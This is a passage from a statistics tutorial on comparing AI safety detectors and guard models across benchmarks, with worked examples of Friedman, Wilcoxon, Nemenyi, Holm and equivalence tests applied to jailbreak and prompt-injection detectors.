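| Synthetic, 100 examples | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 examples | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The squared mean ranks sum to 2.25 + 2.25 + 9 = 13.5, and *k*(*k* + 1)²/4 is 12. The statistic is therefore 48/12 × 1.5 = 6.0, and Kendall's W is 6/8 = 0.75. The chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom gives p = 0.0498, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The Iman-Davenport correction gives F = 3 × 6 / (8 − 6) = 9 and p = 0.016. But the exact p-value is 0.069, which is above that threshold.

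There are six ways to rank three detectors, so four blocks allow 6⁴ = 1,296 sets of rankings, all equally likely if the detectors are equivalent. The statistic is 6.0 or more in 90 of these sets, so the exact p-value is 90/1,296 ≈ 0.069.

The chi-squared approximation is inaccurate here because the statistic is discrete. Its only possible values above 6.0 are 6.5 and 8.0, while the chi-squared distribution is continuous and assigns probability to the values in between. The approximate p-value of 0.0498 falls between the exact probability of a statistic of at least 6.0 (0.069) and that of at least 6.5 (0.042).

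The Iman-Davenport version fails for a different reason. Its denominator is the difference between the statistic's maximum and its observed value, and that difference is only 2 here. If all four blocks agreed perfectly, the denominator would be zero, F would be infinite and p would be zero, although chance alone produces perfect agreement in 6 of the 1,296 cases. The correction is meant for larger tables. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland give a rule of thumb that the chi-squared approximation needs more than ten data sets and more than five algorithms, and refer readers to exact critical values for smaller tables. An evaluator with four blocks should report the exact p-value, not the smallest of the three p-values.

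A more serious problem with this calculation is that the four blocks are two data sources crossed with two training budgets, not four separate sources. For a claim about sources, *N* is 2. If we average each detector's F1 over the two budgets and rank again, the statistic falls to 3.0 and the exact p-value rises to 0.50.

The mean ranks also hide the crossover between A and B. A ranks first on human-written data and B ranks first on synthetic data, so both have a mean rank of 1.5, and the Friedman statistic reflects only C's consistent last place. Detecting the crossover requires a test of interaction.

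Finally, the test uses one score per cell and ignores how precise it is. Demšar assumes that the scores are reliable. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two means of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. A leads B by 2 points on human-written data with 1,000 examples. If that were the true gap, repeating the experiment would reverse their ranks about one time in nine.

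### Two detectors, or separate sets of conditions

Three related tests cover the other common designs. The p-values in the table come from the invented grid. Those in the right-hand column result from wrongly ignoring which scores belong to the same condition.

| | Same conditions for every detector | Separate conditions for each detector |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors (A and C) | Wilcoxon signed-rank, p = 0.125 | Mann-Whitney, p = 0.49 |
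| Three detectors | Friedman, p = 0.069 | Kruskal-Wallis, p = 0.44 |

Demšar recommends the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, for comparing two classifiers across several data sets. The evaluator subtracts one detector's score from the other's on each benchmark and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The evaluator then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The two sums should be similar if the detectors are equivalent. To get the p-value, the evaluator looks up the smaller sum in a table.

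For A and B, the differences are +6, +2, −4 and −9. A's wins have ranks 3 and 1 and B's have ranks 2 and 4, so the rank sums are 4 and 6 and p = 0.875. A beats C in all four conditions, which gives p = 0.125, the lowest value that four pairs allow. Demšar's example compares two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant because the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21.

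The Wilcoxon test uses more information than the Friedman test, which for two detectors only counts wins, but it assumes that a gap of 9 points on one benchmark means more than a gap of 4 on another. This assumption is weaker than the t-test's, but it can fail when scores on one benchmark are close to the maximum.

The Mann-Whitney test (1947) compares every score in one group with every score in a second, independent group and counts how often the score from the first group is higher. Dividing this count by the number of pairs gives the AUROC when the first group is harmful prompts and the second is benign prompts. William Kruskal and Allen Wallis extended the idea to three or more groups in 1952 by ranking all the scores together.

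The Kruskal-Wallis test ranks all twelve scores in the grid together, from 62 to 84. C's 80 on human-written data therefore ranks above A's 74 on synthetic data, although C scores below A in every condition. Differences between the conditions obscure those between the detectors, and p rises to about 0.44. The test would be appropriate for comparing training runs within a single condition, if each run has its own seed and data sample and the runs of A are not linked to the runs of B.

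### Holding out whole sources

Benchmark scores show how detectors perform on new sources only if the detectors were not trained on the benchmark's sources. Fomin's probes read the activations of four language models, and holding out whole datasets lowered their AUROC by 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) to 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B). The loss also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another.

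Fomin lists the accuracy of three types of probe for Llama-3.1-8B on each of 17 held-out datasets. The probes are a logistic regression on the raw activations, a small neural network, and a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much larger set of mostly inactive features. Ranking the probes within each dataset gives mean ranks of 2.24 for the raw probe, 2.12 for the autoencoder probe and 1.65 for the neural network. The Friedman statistic, corrected for ties, is 3.50 (p = 0.17). The Iman-Davenport version gives p = 0.18, so the two approximations agree with 17 blocks. Kendall's W is only 0.10.

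These 17 sources therefore provide little evidence that any of the probes will outperform the others on a new source. The paper's confidence intervals make the differences look more certain. The pooled AUROC is 0.912 for the raw probe (interval 0.911 to 0.915) and 0.841 for the neural network (0.839 to 0.843). The AUROC and accuracy results differ partly because pooled AUROC also compares scores between datasets, while accuracy uses a fixed threshold. But the intervals are so narrow because their unit is the prompt, so they apply only to further prompts from the same 17 datasets.

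The Friedman result needs some caution too, because the mean rank partly reflects the mix of datasets. A probe that flags more inputs than the others will tend to rank high on the six wholly malicious datasets and low on the five wholly benign ones. The held-out results also depend on one another, because the training sets for any two of them share 15 of the 17 datasets.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* tests monitors that read a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm when the attacks no longer resemble any known method. The researchers held out each of eleven attack methods (the sources) in turn, across 330 configurations that varied the protected model, the seed and other settings. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the held-out sources, not the configurations. Persist-3, which uses only recent prompts, detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen method (confidence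 interval 33.5% to 62.7%). SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%).

Treating the 330 configurations as independent would have given an interval for Persist-3 at most 11 points wide. The actual interval is 29 points wide, which implies a design effect of at least seven. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eleven attack methods, so running more seeds would do little to reduce it.

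Both monitors were run on the same streams, so their overlapping intervals aren't enough to determine whether SR-DKW is better. That would require a paired bootstrap over attack methods, which gives an interval for the 19-point difference itself.

In another experiment, the researchers added each monitor to two existing detectors. The share of successful attacks that the system intercepted rose by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, and all four intervals exclude zero. This is a weak test because a monitor can only add interventions, so the change could never have been negative. The useful comparison is between the gain and the extra interventions, which affected 8.0% to 16.1% of the prompts in streams with an unseen attack.

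### What ranks discard

Fomin's raw probe has the worst mean rank of the three but the best mean accuracy over the 17 datasets, 80.6% against 79.7% for the neural network. The neural network beats the probe on eleven datasets, usually by a small margin, ties on two and loses on four. It loses by 25.6 points on llmail, a collection of attacks. Without that dataset, the neural network would also have the higher mean accuracy, by 0.7 points. The Wilcoxon test, which gives more weight to larger gaps, gives only weak evidence that the neural network is better (p = 0.34).

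Both summaries are valid. A company that expects traffic like llmail would prefer the raw probe. One that doesn't know what traffic to expect might care about how often each probe outperforms the other, or about each probe's worst result, which for both is on HarmBench.

The comparison between two methods by mean rank can also change with the other methods in the table. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) lists this weakness with the loss of magnitude, citing 2016 work by Benavoli, Corani and Mangili. Suppose an evaluator adds to the invented grid a detector D that scores one point below A in every condition. On human-written data, D ranks between A and B, which pushes B to third place. On synthetic data, B stays first and A second. B's mean rank worsens from 1.5 to 2.0 and A's stays at 1.5, so A now leads B, although neither detector's scores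 have changed. This can easily happen in practice because safety leaderboards often include several sizes or versions of one guard model.

*MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) proposes Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics to account for the size of score differences, which ordinary ranks discard. On each data set, the method multiplies a detector's rank by a weight, which is the gap between the best and worst scores divided by the gap between the detector's own score and the worst. The best detector gets a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a detector's score approaches the worst. For the worst detector, the formula would divide by zero, so its weight is instead the largest of the other weights plus the largest jump between successive weights. A permutation test shuffles the scores within each data set and measures how often the shuffled scores spread the weighted ranks as widely as the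 original scores do.

The evidence for the weighted ranks consists of six synthetic scenarios. In one, method A scores 0.95 against B's 0.50 on twenty data sets, and B scores 0.95 against A's 0.94 on another twenty. Ordinary ranks tie the two methods, while the weighted ranks put A clearly ahead, as most people would want.

Another, less reassuring scenario simulates eight methods on 40 data sets, with true accuracies of 0.92 for method A and 0.85 for method D and random noise of 0.02 per method. The average difference between A and D then has a standard error of about 0.0045, so the true difference of 0.07 is about 16 standard errors. Ordinary rank tests detect this difference, but the weighted version does not. Rajabinasab and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the two methods could occasionally swap places on a single data set, but that is a different question from whether one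 is better on average.

A and B also tie on the invented grid when ranks are weighted. Both have a mean weighted rank of 3.5, and C has 15. B's largest win over A is 9 points and A's largest over B is 6, but the weights scale each gap by the distance to C in the same condition, which makes the two wins count equally. The outcome therefore depends on the weakest detector in the table. If C had scored 60 instead of 70 on human-written data with 100 examples, B's mean weighted rank would improve to 2.25 and B would beat A. Rajabinasab and colleagues let researchers decide whether to use the method alongside ordinary ranks, instead of them, or not at all. Printing the full table of scores next to the mean ranks is simpler and loses no information.

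### Benchmarks that share prompts or labels

The Friedman test treats every benchmark as an independent block. Copying the four conditions of the invented grid would double *N* to 8 and leave the mean ranks unchanged. The statistic would double to 12 and the chi-squared p-value would drop from 0.0498 to 0.0025, even though the copies add no information. Many real benchmarks overlap, though they are rarely exact copies.

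Some data sources share prompts. Fomin merged two of his datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both come from password-guarding games with identical system prompts. He warns that when datasets share methodology, holding one out understates how much performance will drop in deployment. The eleven attack methods in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* also overlap, because they target harmful requests from the same two collections.

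Benchmarks can also share the model that wrote or labelled their prompts. A detector that has learned the patterns in that model's output may win on all of them for that one reason, much as Ministral did on the prompts that another Mistral model had written for BELLS-O. Labelling models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. For *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that combines seven existing ones, Hu (2026) had a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the benchmark labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87, and their agreement with each other was 0.92. Models that make the same errors would agree more with each other than with the benchmark labels, but the difference here is too small on 150 items to prove that these two do.

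Recent work on guard models often reports average rank as a main result. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA-Guard, the model it introduces, has the best average rank across seven safety benchmarks held out of its training. The more these benchmarks overlap, the less this result supports a claim about an eighth. There is no standard correction for partial overlap, but an evaluator can group benchmarks that share prompts or a labelling model, average each detector's ranks within a group, and run the test with one block per group. If the conclusion changes, the original p-value relied on counting the same evidence more than once.

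### How stable rankings are

Hu checked whether Safety-Flag's ranking depends on the number of items or on any one benchmark. The main table ranks five general-purpose language models, prompted to act as detectors, on about 200 items from each of the seven benchmarks. With about 100 items per benchmark, the ranking nearly matched the full one, with a Spearman correlation (the correlation between two sets of ranks) of at least 0.99. Leaving out any one benchmark did not change the order.

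This stability is partly due to the choice of models. The five F1 scores are 0.824, 0.793, 0.733, 0.639 and 0.443, so the closest two are 3 points apart. Hu also tested four models that scored 0.863, 0.853, 0.843 and 0.813, but left them out of the ranking for reasons including mixed numerical precision and having only one run. A ranking that included them would have several gaps of about one point near the top, where users pay most attention, and would probably be less stable. Leaving out one benchmark is also a mild test, because the other six stay the same. The order also depends on the measure. OLMo-2-7B ranks fourth on F1 but has the lowest false-positive rate of the five, 9.8%, because it misses 54% of harmful items.

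Rankings can also change when the evaluator changes the labels. Many safety benchmarks use a language model to judge whether a response is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares twelve versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each version to six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 requests. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording.

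The order of the six models changed less than the rates. The mean Kendall's tau between pairs of rankings was 0.89. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so on average fewer than one of the 15 model pairs was in opposite orders. DeepSeek was almost always the least safe and MiniMax M2 among the safest, while models in the middle changed places.

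Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and recorded how often at least two of the twelve versions of the judge's instructions disagreed about which of two models was safer. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet, this happened in 83.6% of the resamples. One dissenting version is enough to count, so the figure sounds worse than it is. In the original data, Sonnet had the lower harmful rate under nine versions, GLM-5 under two, and they tied under one. Sonnet led by 2.1 to 7.2 points under the versions that had the judge assess each claim in a response separately, but the two models were within 1.8 points of each other under those that had it give a single overall assessment. Sonnet was also judging its own responses, which is a reason to distrust this pair in particular.

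These rankings are of models that produce harmful text, not of detectors. The instability may be smaller or larger when a judge's labels are used to score detectors, and it probably depends on the content. The harmful rate for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, varied by 39.6 points between versions of the instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points.

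## Finding which detectors differ after an overall test

After a significant overall test, evaluators make post-hoc comparisons, usually of every pair, to find which detectors differ. The number of pairs grows from three with three detectors to 45 with ten, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, the Bonferroni correction reduced the family-wise error rate from 19% to 4.2%.

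### Correcting for the number of tests

Bonferroni's correction is safe but stricter than necessary. In 1979 Sture Holm published a version that gradually relaxes the threshold. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and retains that null hypothesis and all the later ones.

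Suppose the three pairs among three detectors give these p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni rejects only the first null hypothesis, while Holm rejects all three. If the smallest p-value had been 0.018, Holm would have stopped at the first step and rejected none, even with the other two p-values unchanged.

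Holm's procedure still keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose two of the three null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure reaches the first true one, it can have rejected only the false one, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/2. The chance that either of the two true null hypotheses produces a p-value that small is at most 5%. The argument works for any number of tests, even if they depend on one another. Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's remaining advantages are that it is simpler and that matching confidence intervals are easy to build.

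If detectors A and B have different true means, C cannot equal both, so at least one of the other two null hypotheses must also be false. Juliet Shaffer used this in 1986 to raise Holm's later thresholds, which become 0.0167, 0.05 and 0.05 for three detectors. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, compared four procedures on the ten pairs among five classifiers, using results from 30 data sets. They found four differences by dividing the threshold by ten, five with Holm's procedure, six with Shaffer's, and eight with Bergmann and Hommel's, which checks every logically possible combination of equal pairs.

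Other procedures control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences an evaluator reports. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard one in 1995. It compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. For p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, Holm rejects one null hypothesis and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects all three. The guarantee is weaker, since on average up to 5% of reported differences may be false, and it requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. Demšar considers this approach less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher has to decide what share of false findings is acceptable. It seems reasonable for choosing which of hundreds of detector and attack combinations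 to test further.

When Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on real data, 5 of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05, but only 3 remained significant after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. One of those three had p = 0.0034 when he analysed the same data with a mixed model, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Under Bonferroni's correction, whether that pair counts as different therefore depends on which of the two reasonable analyses the evaluator chose.

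### Choosing a procedure for the design

The post-hoc procedure should use the same kind of data as the overall test:

| Overall test | Every pair | Each detector against one baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Nemenyi, or Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Holm | Bonferroni-Dunn, or Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Holm |
| Kruskal-Wallis | Dunn | Dunn, corrected for the baseline pairs only |
| ANOVA | Tukey | Dunnett |
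| Cochran's Q | McNemar tests with Holm | McNemar tests with Holm |

John Tukey's 1949 procedure calculates how large the gap between the highest and lowest of several means could plausibly be if all the true means were equal. Two means are significantly different only if they differ by more than this amount. In the invented grid, detectors A, B and C have mean F1 scores of 74, 83 and 71 on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples, each with a standard error of 1.15 points. The critical value for three detectors and six degrees of freedom is 4.34, so the required gap is 4.34 × 1.15 = 5.0 points. B is therefore significantly better than A and C in this condition, but A's 3-point lead over C is not significant.

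If the evaluator had named B as the baseline in advance, Charles Dunnett's 1955 procedure would apply. It corrects for only the two comparisons with B, which lowers the required gap to 4.7 points. The reduction grows with the number of detectors, because ten detectors form 45 pairs but only nine comparisons with a baseline.

Tukey's guarantee is exact only when every detector has the same number of scores and the errors are independent with equal variance. For unbalanced designs and mixed models, Mandujano Reyes recommends Holm or Bonferroni if the evaluator needs a firm guarantee.

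Olive Jean Dunn's 1964 procedure reuses the joint ranking from the Kruskal-Wallis test. With *M* scores in total, it divides the difference between two detectors' mean ranks by √(*M*(*M* + 1)/12 × (1/*nᵢ* + 1/*nⱼ*)), where *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* are the numbers of scores for the two detectors, and treats the result as a normal *z*. Suppose that in the same condition all three runs of B score higher than all three of A, which score higher than all three of C. The mean ranks are 8 for B, 5 for A and 2 for C, and the divisor is 2.24. B and C differ (p = 0.007, or 0.022 after multiplying by three), but for B and A the p-value is 0.18 even before correction. Dunn's procedure misses the 9-point gap that Tukey's procedure detected because ranking the scores discards the size of the gap.

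### Nemenyi's test and the critical-difference diagram

After a Friedman test, the usual procedure for all pairs is one that Peter Nemenyi described in 1963. Two detectors differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

CD = *q* √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*))

Here *k* is the number of detectors and *N* is the number of blocks. The square root is the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks when every order is equally likely. The multiplier *q* comes from the distribution used in Tukey's procedure and grows with the number of detectors. At the 0.05 level, it is 1.960 for two detectors, 2.343 for three and 3.164 for ten.

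For the whole grid, with three detectors and four blocks, the critical difference is 2.343 × √0.5 = 1.657. A and B both have a mean rank of 1.5 and C has 3, so the largest gap is 1.5 and no pair differs significantly. Two approximate versions of the Friedman test nevertheless rejected the null hypothesis. If only the two data sources count as blocks, the critical difference rises to 2.343. No result could then be significant, because mean ranks among three detectors can't be more than 2 apart.

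For Fomin's three probes, tested on 17 held-out datasets, the critical difference is 0.80 and the largest gap is 0.59. A gap of that size would be significant with 32 datasets.

Demšar introduced the critical-difference diagram to display such results. It marks each detector's mean rank on a horizontal line, and a thick bar joins any group whose members do not differ significantly. For the invented grid, one bar would join all three detectors.

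Demšar's example compares four versions of a decision-tree program, one untuned and three tuned, on 14 data sets. The overall test is significant, but the best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, less than the critical difference of 1.25. He concludes that some versions differ but that there is too little data to tell which. At the looser 0.10 level, the untuned program is significantly worse than two of the tuned versions, while the third tuned version lies between them and does not differ significantly from any other. In the diagram, one bar would link the third version to the untuned program and another would link it to the two better versions. These bars mean that there is too little data to place the third version, not that it is as good as both groups, which is impossible if the groups really differ.

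In the same example, the result depends on which comparison was planned. If the tuned versions are compared only with the untuned program, the Bonferroni-Dunn procedure, which uses Dunn's 1961 correction, lowers the critical difference to 1.16 and finds one tuned version better. Holm's procedure finds two. An evaluator who chose among these procedures after seeing the results could therefore report zero, one or two improvements.

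Misreading software output can also cause mistakes. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, explain that they had read a statistics package's output as mean ranks when it contained rescaled test statistics. A reader noticed that one method had a higher average score than another but a worse rank. The main findings did not change, but some rankings did. Calculating one or two mean ranks by hand would have exposed the error.

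### How other detectors can change the result

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) argue in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that researchers should stop using the Nemenyi test because mean ranks depend on which other detectors are in the table. *Detection coherence of tests* (2026) shows this dependence in a formula. A detector's mean rank is 1 plus the sum, over all the other detectors, of the share of blocks on which each one ranks ahead of it, with ties counted as half.

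Suppose A beats B on 6 of 10 sources. With only these two detectors, the mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. The gap of 0.2 is far below the critical difference of 0.62. Now A's developer adds eight weaker versions of A. They rank between A and B where A wins, and below both where B wins:

| | 6 sources where A wins | 4 sources where B wins | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Eight versions of A | 2 to 9 | 3 to 10 | 2.4 to 9.4 |
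| B | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |

The gap between A and B is now 5.0, which exceeds the critical difference of 4.28, so A is significantly better under the test. The scores of A and B have not changed, and the eight added versions account for 4.8 of the gap. The overall test does not prevent this, because the versions of A keep a consistent order among themselves, which makes that test highly significant.

Extra detectors can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 data sets on which algorithm B was better than algorithm A by 1.5 standard deviations on average. A sign test, which only counts wins, detected this difference 94% of the time. After they added three algorithms that were far better than both, the mean-rank test detected it 4.6% of the time. This left the gap in mean rank between A and B unchanged but raised the critical difference from 0.44 to 0.98, so the test could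 detect the difference only if B won on all 20 data sets.

This happens with real classifiers too. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on 54 data sets, each time adding a different pair drawn from five other classifiers. The two versions differed significantly in seven of the ten resulting tables. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the scores of the two versions.

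Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a sign test or Wilcoxon test and correcting for the number of pairs. The sign test has low power, and the Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences between two detectors are distributed symmetrically. Both also need enough sources. With ten sources, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002, but Holm's first threshold for the 45 pairs among ten detectors is 0.0011, so no pair could be significant even if one detector beat another on every source. The evaluator needs at least eleven sources to test all 45 pairs, or can instead compare nine detectors with one baseline, which raises the first threshold to 0.0056.

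Even with this remedy, whether two classifiers differ significantly can still depend on which others are in the comparison. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) compared four classifiers alongside every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. Under Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, the original four showed four different patterns of significant differences, and the most common pattern appeared in just under half of the 3,876 sets. They propose dropping the correction and reporting the mean difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value for every pair. They point out that developers can currently support a claim of "not significantly worse than the best method" by adding more methods to the comparison.

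This second kind of dependence is less serious. In a Nemenyi test, adding detectors changes the estimated gap between A and B, whereas in corrected Wilcoxon tests it changes only the significance threshold, not the p-value for A and B. If the evaluator reports the uncorrected p-values and the number of tests, readers can apply whatever correction suits their question. Omitting corrections altogether would suit a reader who cares about one pair chosen in advance, but would mislead one who scans 45 p-values for the smallest.

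### Whether the overall test has to come first

Demšar and Mandujano Reyes both recommend making pairwise comparisons only after a significant overall test. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so it doesn't need an overall test. Requiring one can only remove differences that Holm's procedure would have found.

Requiring a significant overall test before comparing pairs sometimes hides a real difference. Suppose ten detectors have independent mean scores, each with a standard error of 1 point. One detector is 2.5 points above the average, one is 2.5 points below, and the other eight are at the average. An overall chi-squared test gives p = 0.19, because it spreads its power over all ten detectors. But the top and bottom detectors differ with p = 0.0004, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011.

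An overall test does matter when the evaluator plans to leave the pairwise tests uncorrected, a method that goes back to Fisher. With three detectors, this method keeps the chance of a false positive at no more than 5%. If all three are equal, the overall test is significant only 5% of the time, and if exactly two are equal, only one pairwise null hypothesis is true. With four detectors, the chance of a false positive can rise to almost 10%. If A equals B and C equals D but the two pairs are far apart, the overall test will nearly always be significant, and the evaluator will then test two true null hypotheses without correction.

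### Which tests belong to one family

To correct for multiple tests, the evaluator has to decide which tests to count together, and that depends on the claim. The grid has three pairs of detectors in each of four conditions, or twelve tests. If the evaluator planned a single comparison, such as A against B on synthetic data with 1,000 examples, the threshold is 0.05. If the evaluator searches the grid for any difference, all twelve tests count and Holm's first threshold is 0.0042. Correcting separately within each condition gives a first threshold of 0.0167, but the chance of a false positive somewhere in the grid can then reach 20%. Separate tests also leave open whether the gap between two detectors varies by condition (an interaction), because a significant gap in one condition and a non-significant gap in another do not show that the gap changed.

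A claim that one detector beats another in *every* condition needs no correction for multiple testing, because all four tests have to be significant at 0.05. If the claim is false in even one condition, that condition's test has at most a 5% chance of being significant.

The family also includes comparisons that the evaluator ruled out after seeing the scores, as when Waibl and colleagues tested only the five leading detectors. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that the family should in principle include every version of a detector that its developers tried and discarded. Nobody outside the team can count those versions, so a fresh test set is a better safeguard than a larger correction.

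Researchers often compare detectors with one test per benchmark. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, reports McNemar tests of the preceding version against Meta's PromptGuard 2 on separate benchmarks. Semalith wins on some, mostly those where false alarms matter, and PromptGuard wins on others, mostly those that measure only recall. The evaluation suite has 22 files. With one test per file, Holm's method would find a difference only if the smallest p-value were at most 0.0023.

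Combining several results into one test also keeps the family small. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting four language models on moral judgments. For each pair of prompting strategies, it ran McNemar's test on each model, converted the four p-values to *z* scores whose sign showed which strategy did better, and combined them by Stouffer's method, which divides the sum of the scores by the square root of their number. If all four models favour the same strategy with p = 0.10, each *z* is 1.645, the combined *z* is 3.29 and p is 0.001. The method assumes independent results, which is doubtful when all four models answer the same questions. Opposite results also cancel out, so the method could hide a crossover between detectors.

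### When two detectors are close enough

A non-significant difference is not evidence that two detectors are equal. *HoloAegis* (2026) introduces a detector that scores prompts using a small bank of stored reference points. On 1,500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of user messages, its AUROC was 0.962 (interval 0.944 to 0.977) and WildGuard's was 0.963 (0.952 to 0.974). The paper calls this a tie because the intervals overlap. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* is more careful when comparing two monitors, claiming neither a winner nor a tie because it has no interval for the difference between their gains.

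To support a claim of equality, the evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The standard procedure, which Donald Schuirmann published in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that A is worse than B by at least the margin, and the other tests the null hypothesis that A is better by at least the margin. If both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the detectors are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

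HoloAegis and WildGuard would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02. Treating their intervals as independent gives a 90% interval for the difference in AUROC of about −0.018 to 0.016, and a paired analysis would probably narrow it. With a margin of 0.01, this rough calculation could not show equivalence. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, based on the consequences of errors. A service that receives a million benign prompts a day would wrongly flag 5,000 more each day if its false-positive rate rose by half a percentage point, so it might need a tighter margin for false positives than for recall.

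Detectors that are equivalent on one measure may differ on others. In the earlier bootstrap example, the two detectors' F1 scores are equivalent within 1.5 points (the 90% interval for the difference is about −1.0 to 1.2), but their recall and false-positive rates differ significantly.

On easy benchmarks, a non-significant result may be unavoidable. *Semalith v1.4* reports no significant difference from PromptGuard 2 on SimpleSafetyTests, where both were at least 96% accurate. The benchmark has 100 prompts, so each detector made at most four errors. Even if one detector made four errors and the other made none, McNemar's exact test would not reach significance.

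Bayesian methods can directly give the probability that two classifiers are equivalent. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test in which the researcher sets a region of practical equivalence, or "rope". For two time series classifiers compared on 108 data sets, the test gave a 77.7% probability that one was meaningfully better and a 17.3% probability that the difference was negligible, which leaves about 5% that the other was better. These probabilities depend on the width of the region and the prior assumptions.

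Showing equivalence usually takes more data than researchers collect. Suppose two detectors have exactly the same recall but disagree on 9.5% of harmful prompts, as in the earlier McNemar example. An evaluator would need about 8,100 independent harmful prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that their recall is equivalent within 1 percentage point.

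## Testing whether a detector's advantage depends on the condition

A detector may lead on one source and trail on another because its advantage really depends on the source, or by chance. Testing each source separately does not show which. In the earlier McNemar example, A alone caught 60 of 1,000 harmful prompts and B alone caught 35, a lead of 2.5 points for A (p = 0.014). Suppose A alone catches 40 of 1,000 harmful prompts from a second source and B alone catches 55. B leads by 1.5 points on this source, which is not significant (p = 0.15).

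The interaction is the difference between A's leads on the two sources, which is 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4.0 points. Each lead has a standard error of 0.97 points, and because the two sets of prompts are independent, the standard error of the interaction is √(0.97² + 0.97²), or about 1.4 points. That gives p = 0.004. A's advantage therefore depends on the source, even though the test on the second source alone was not significant.

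### The factorial model

When the replicates are training runs, the standard method is analysis of variance with two or more factors. Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie published an early version in 1923, in a study of whether potato varieties respond differently to manure. For detectors and data sources, the model is

*yᵢⱼₖ* = μ + α*ᵢ* + β*ⱼ* + (αβ)*ᵢⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼₖ*

where *yᵢⱼₖ* is the score of detector *i* on source *j* in training run *k*, μ is the overall mean, α*ᵢ* is how far the detector's average lies above or below μ, β*ⱼ* is the same for the source, and ε*ᵢⱼₖ* is the variation between runs. The interaction term (αβ)*ᵢⱼ* is whatever remains of the cell's mean after the model has added up the other effects.

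In the invented grid, A averages 81 on human-written data over the two training budgets. The overall mean is 74.3, A's effect is +1.2 and the effect of human-written data is +3.3, which add up to 78.8. The interaction term for A on human-written data is the difference, +2.2. The same calculation for B gives −3.1.

A leads B by 4 points on human-written data and trails by 6.5 on synthetic data, so the interaction contrast is 10.5 points. With a standard deviation of 2 between runs and three runs per cell, a cell mean has a variance of 4/3. A's lead on each source is the average of two differences between cell means, so its variance is also 4/3. The contrast is the difference between the two leads, so its variance is 8/3 and its standard error is 1.63 points. Dividing 10.5 by 1.63 gives *t* = 6.4 with 24 degrees of freedom (36 runs minus 12 cells), and p < 0.0001.

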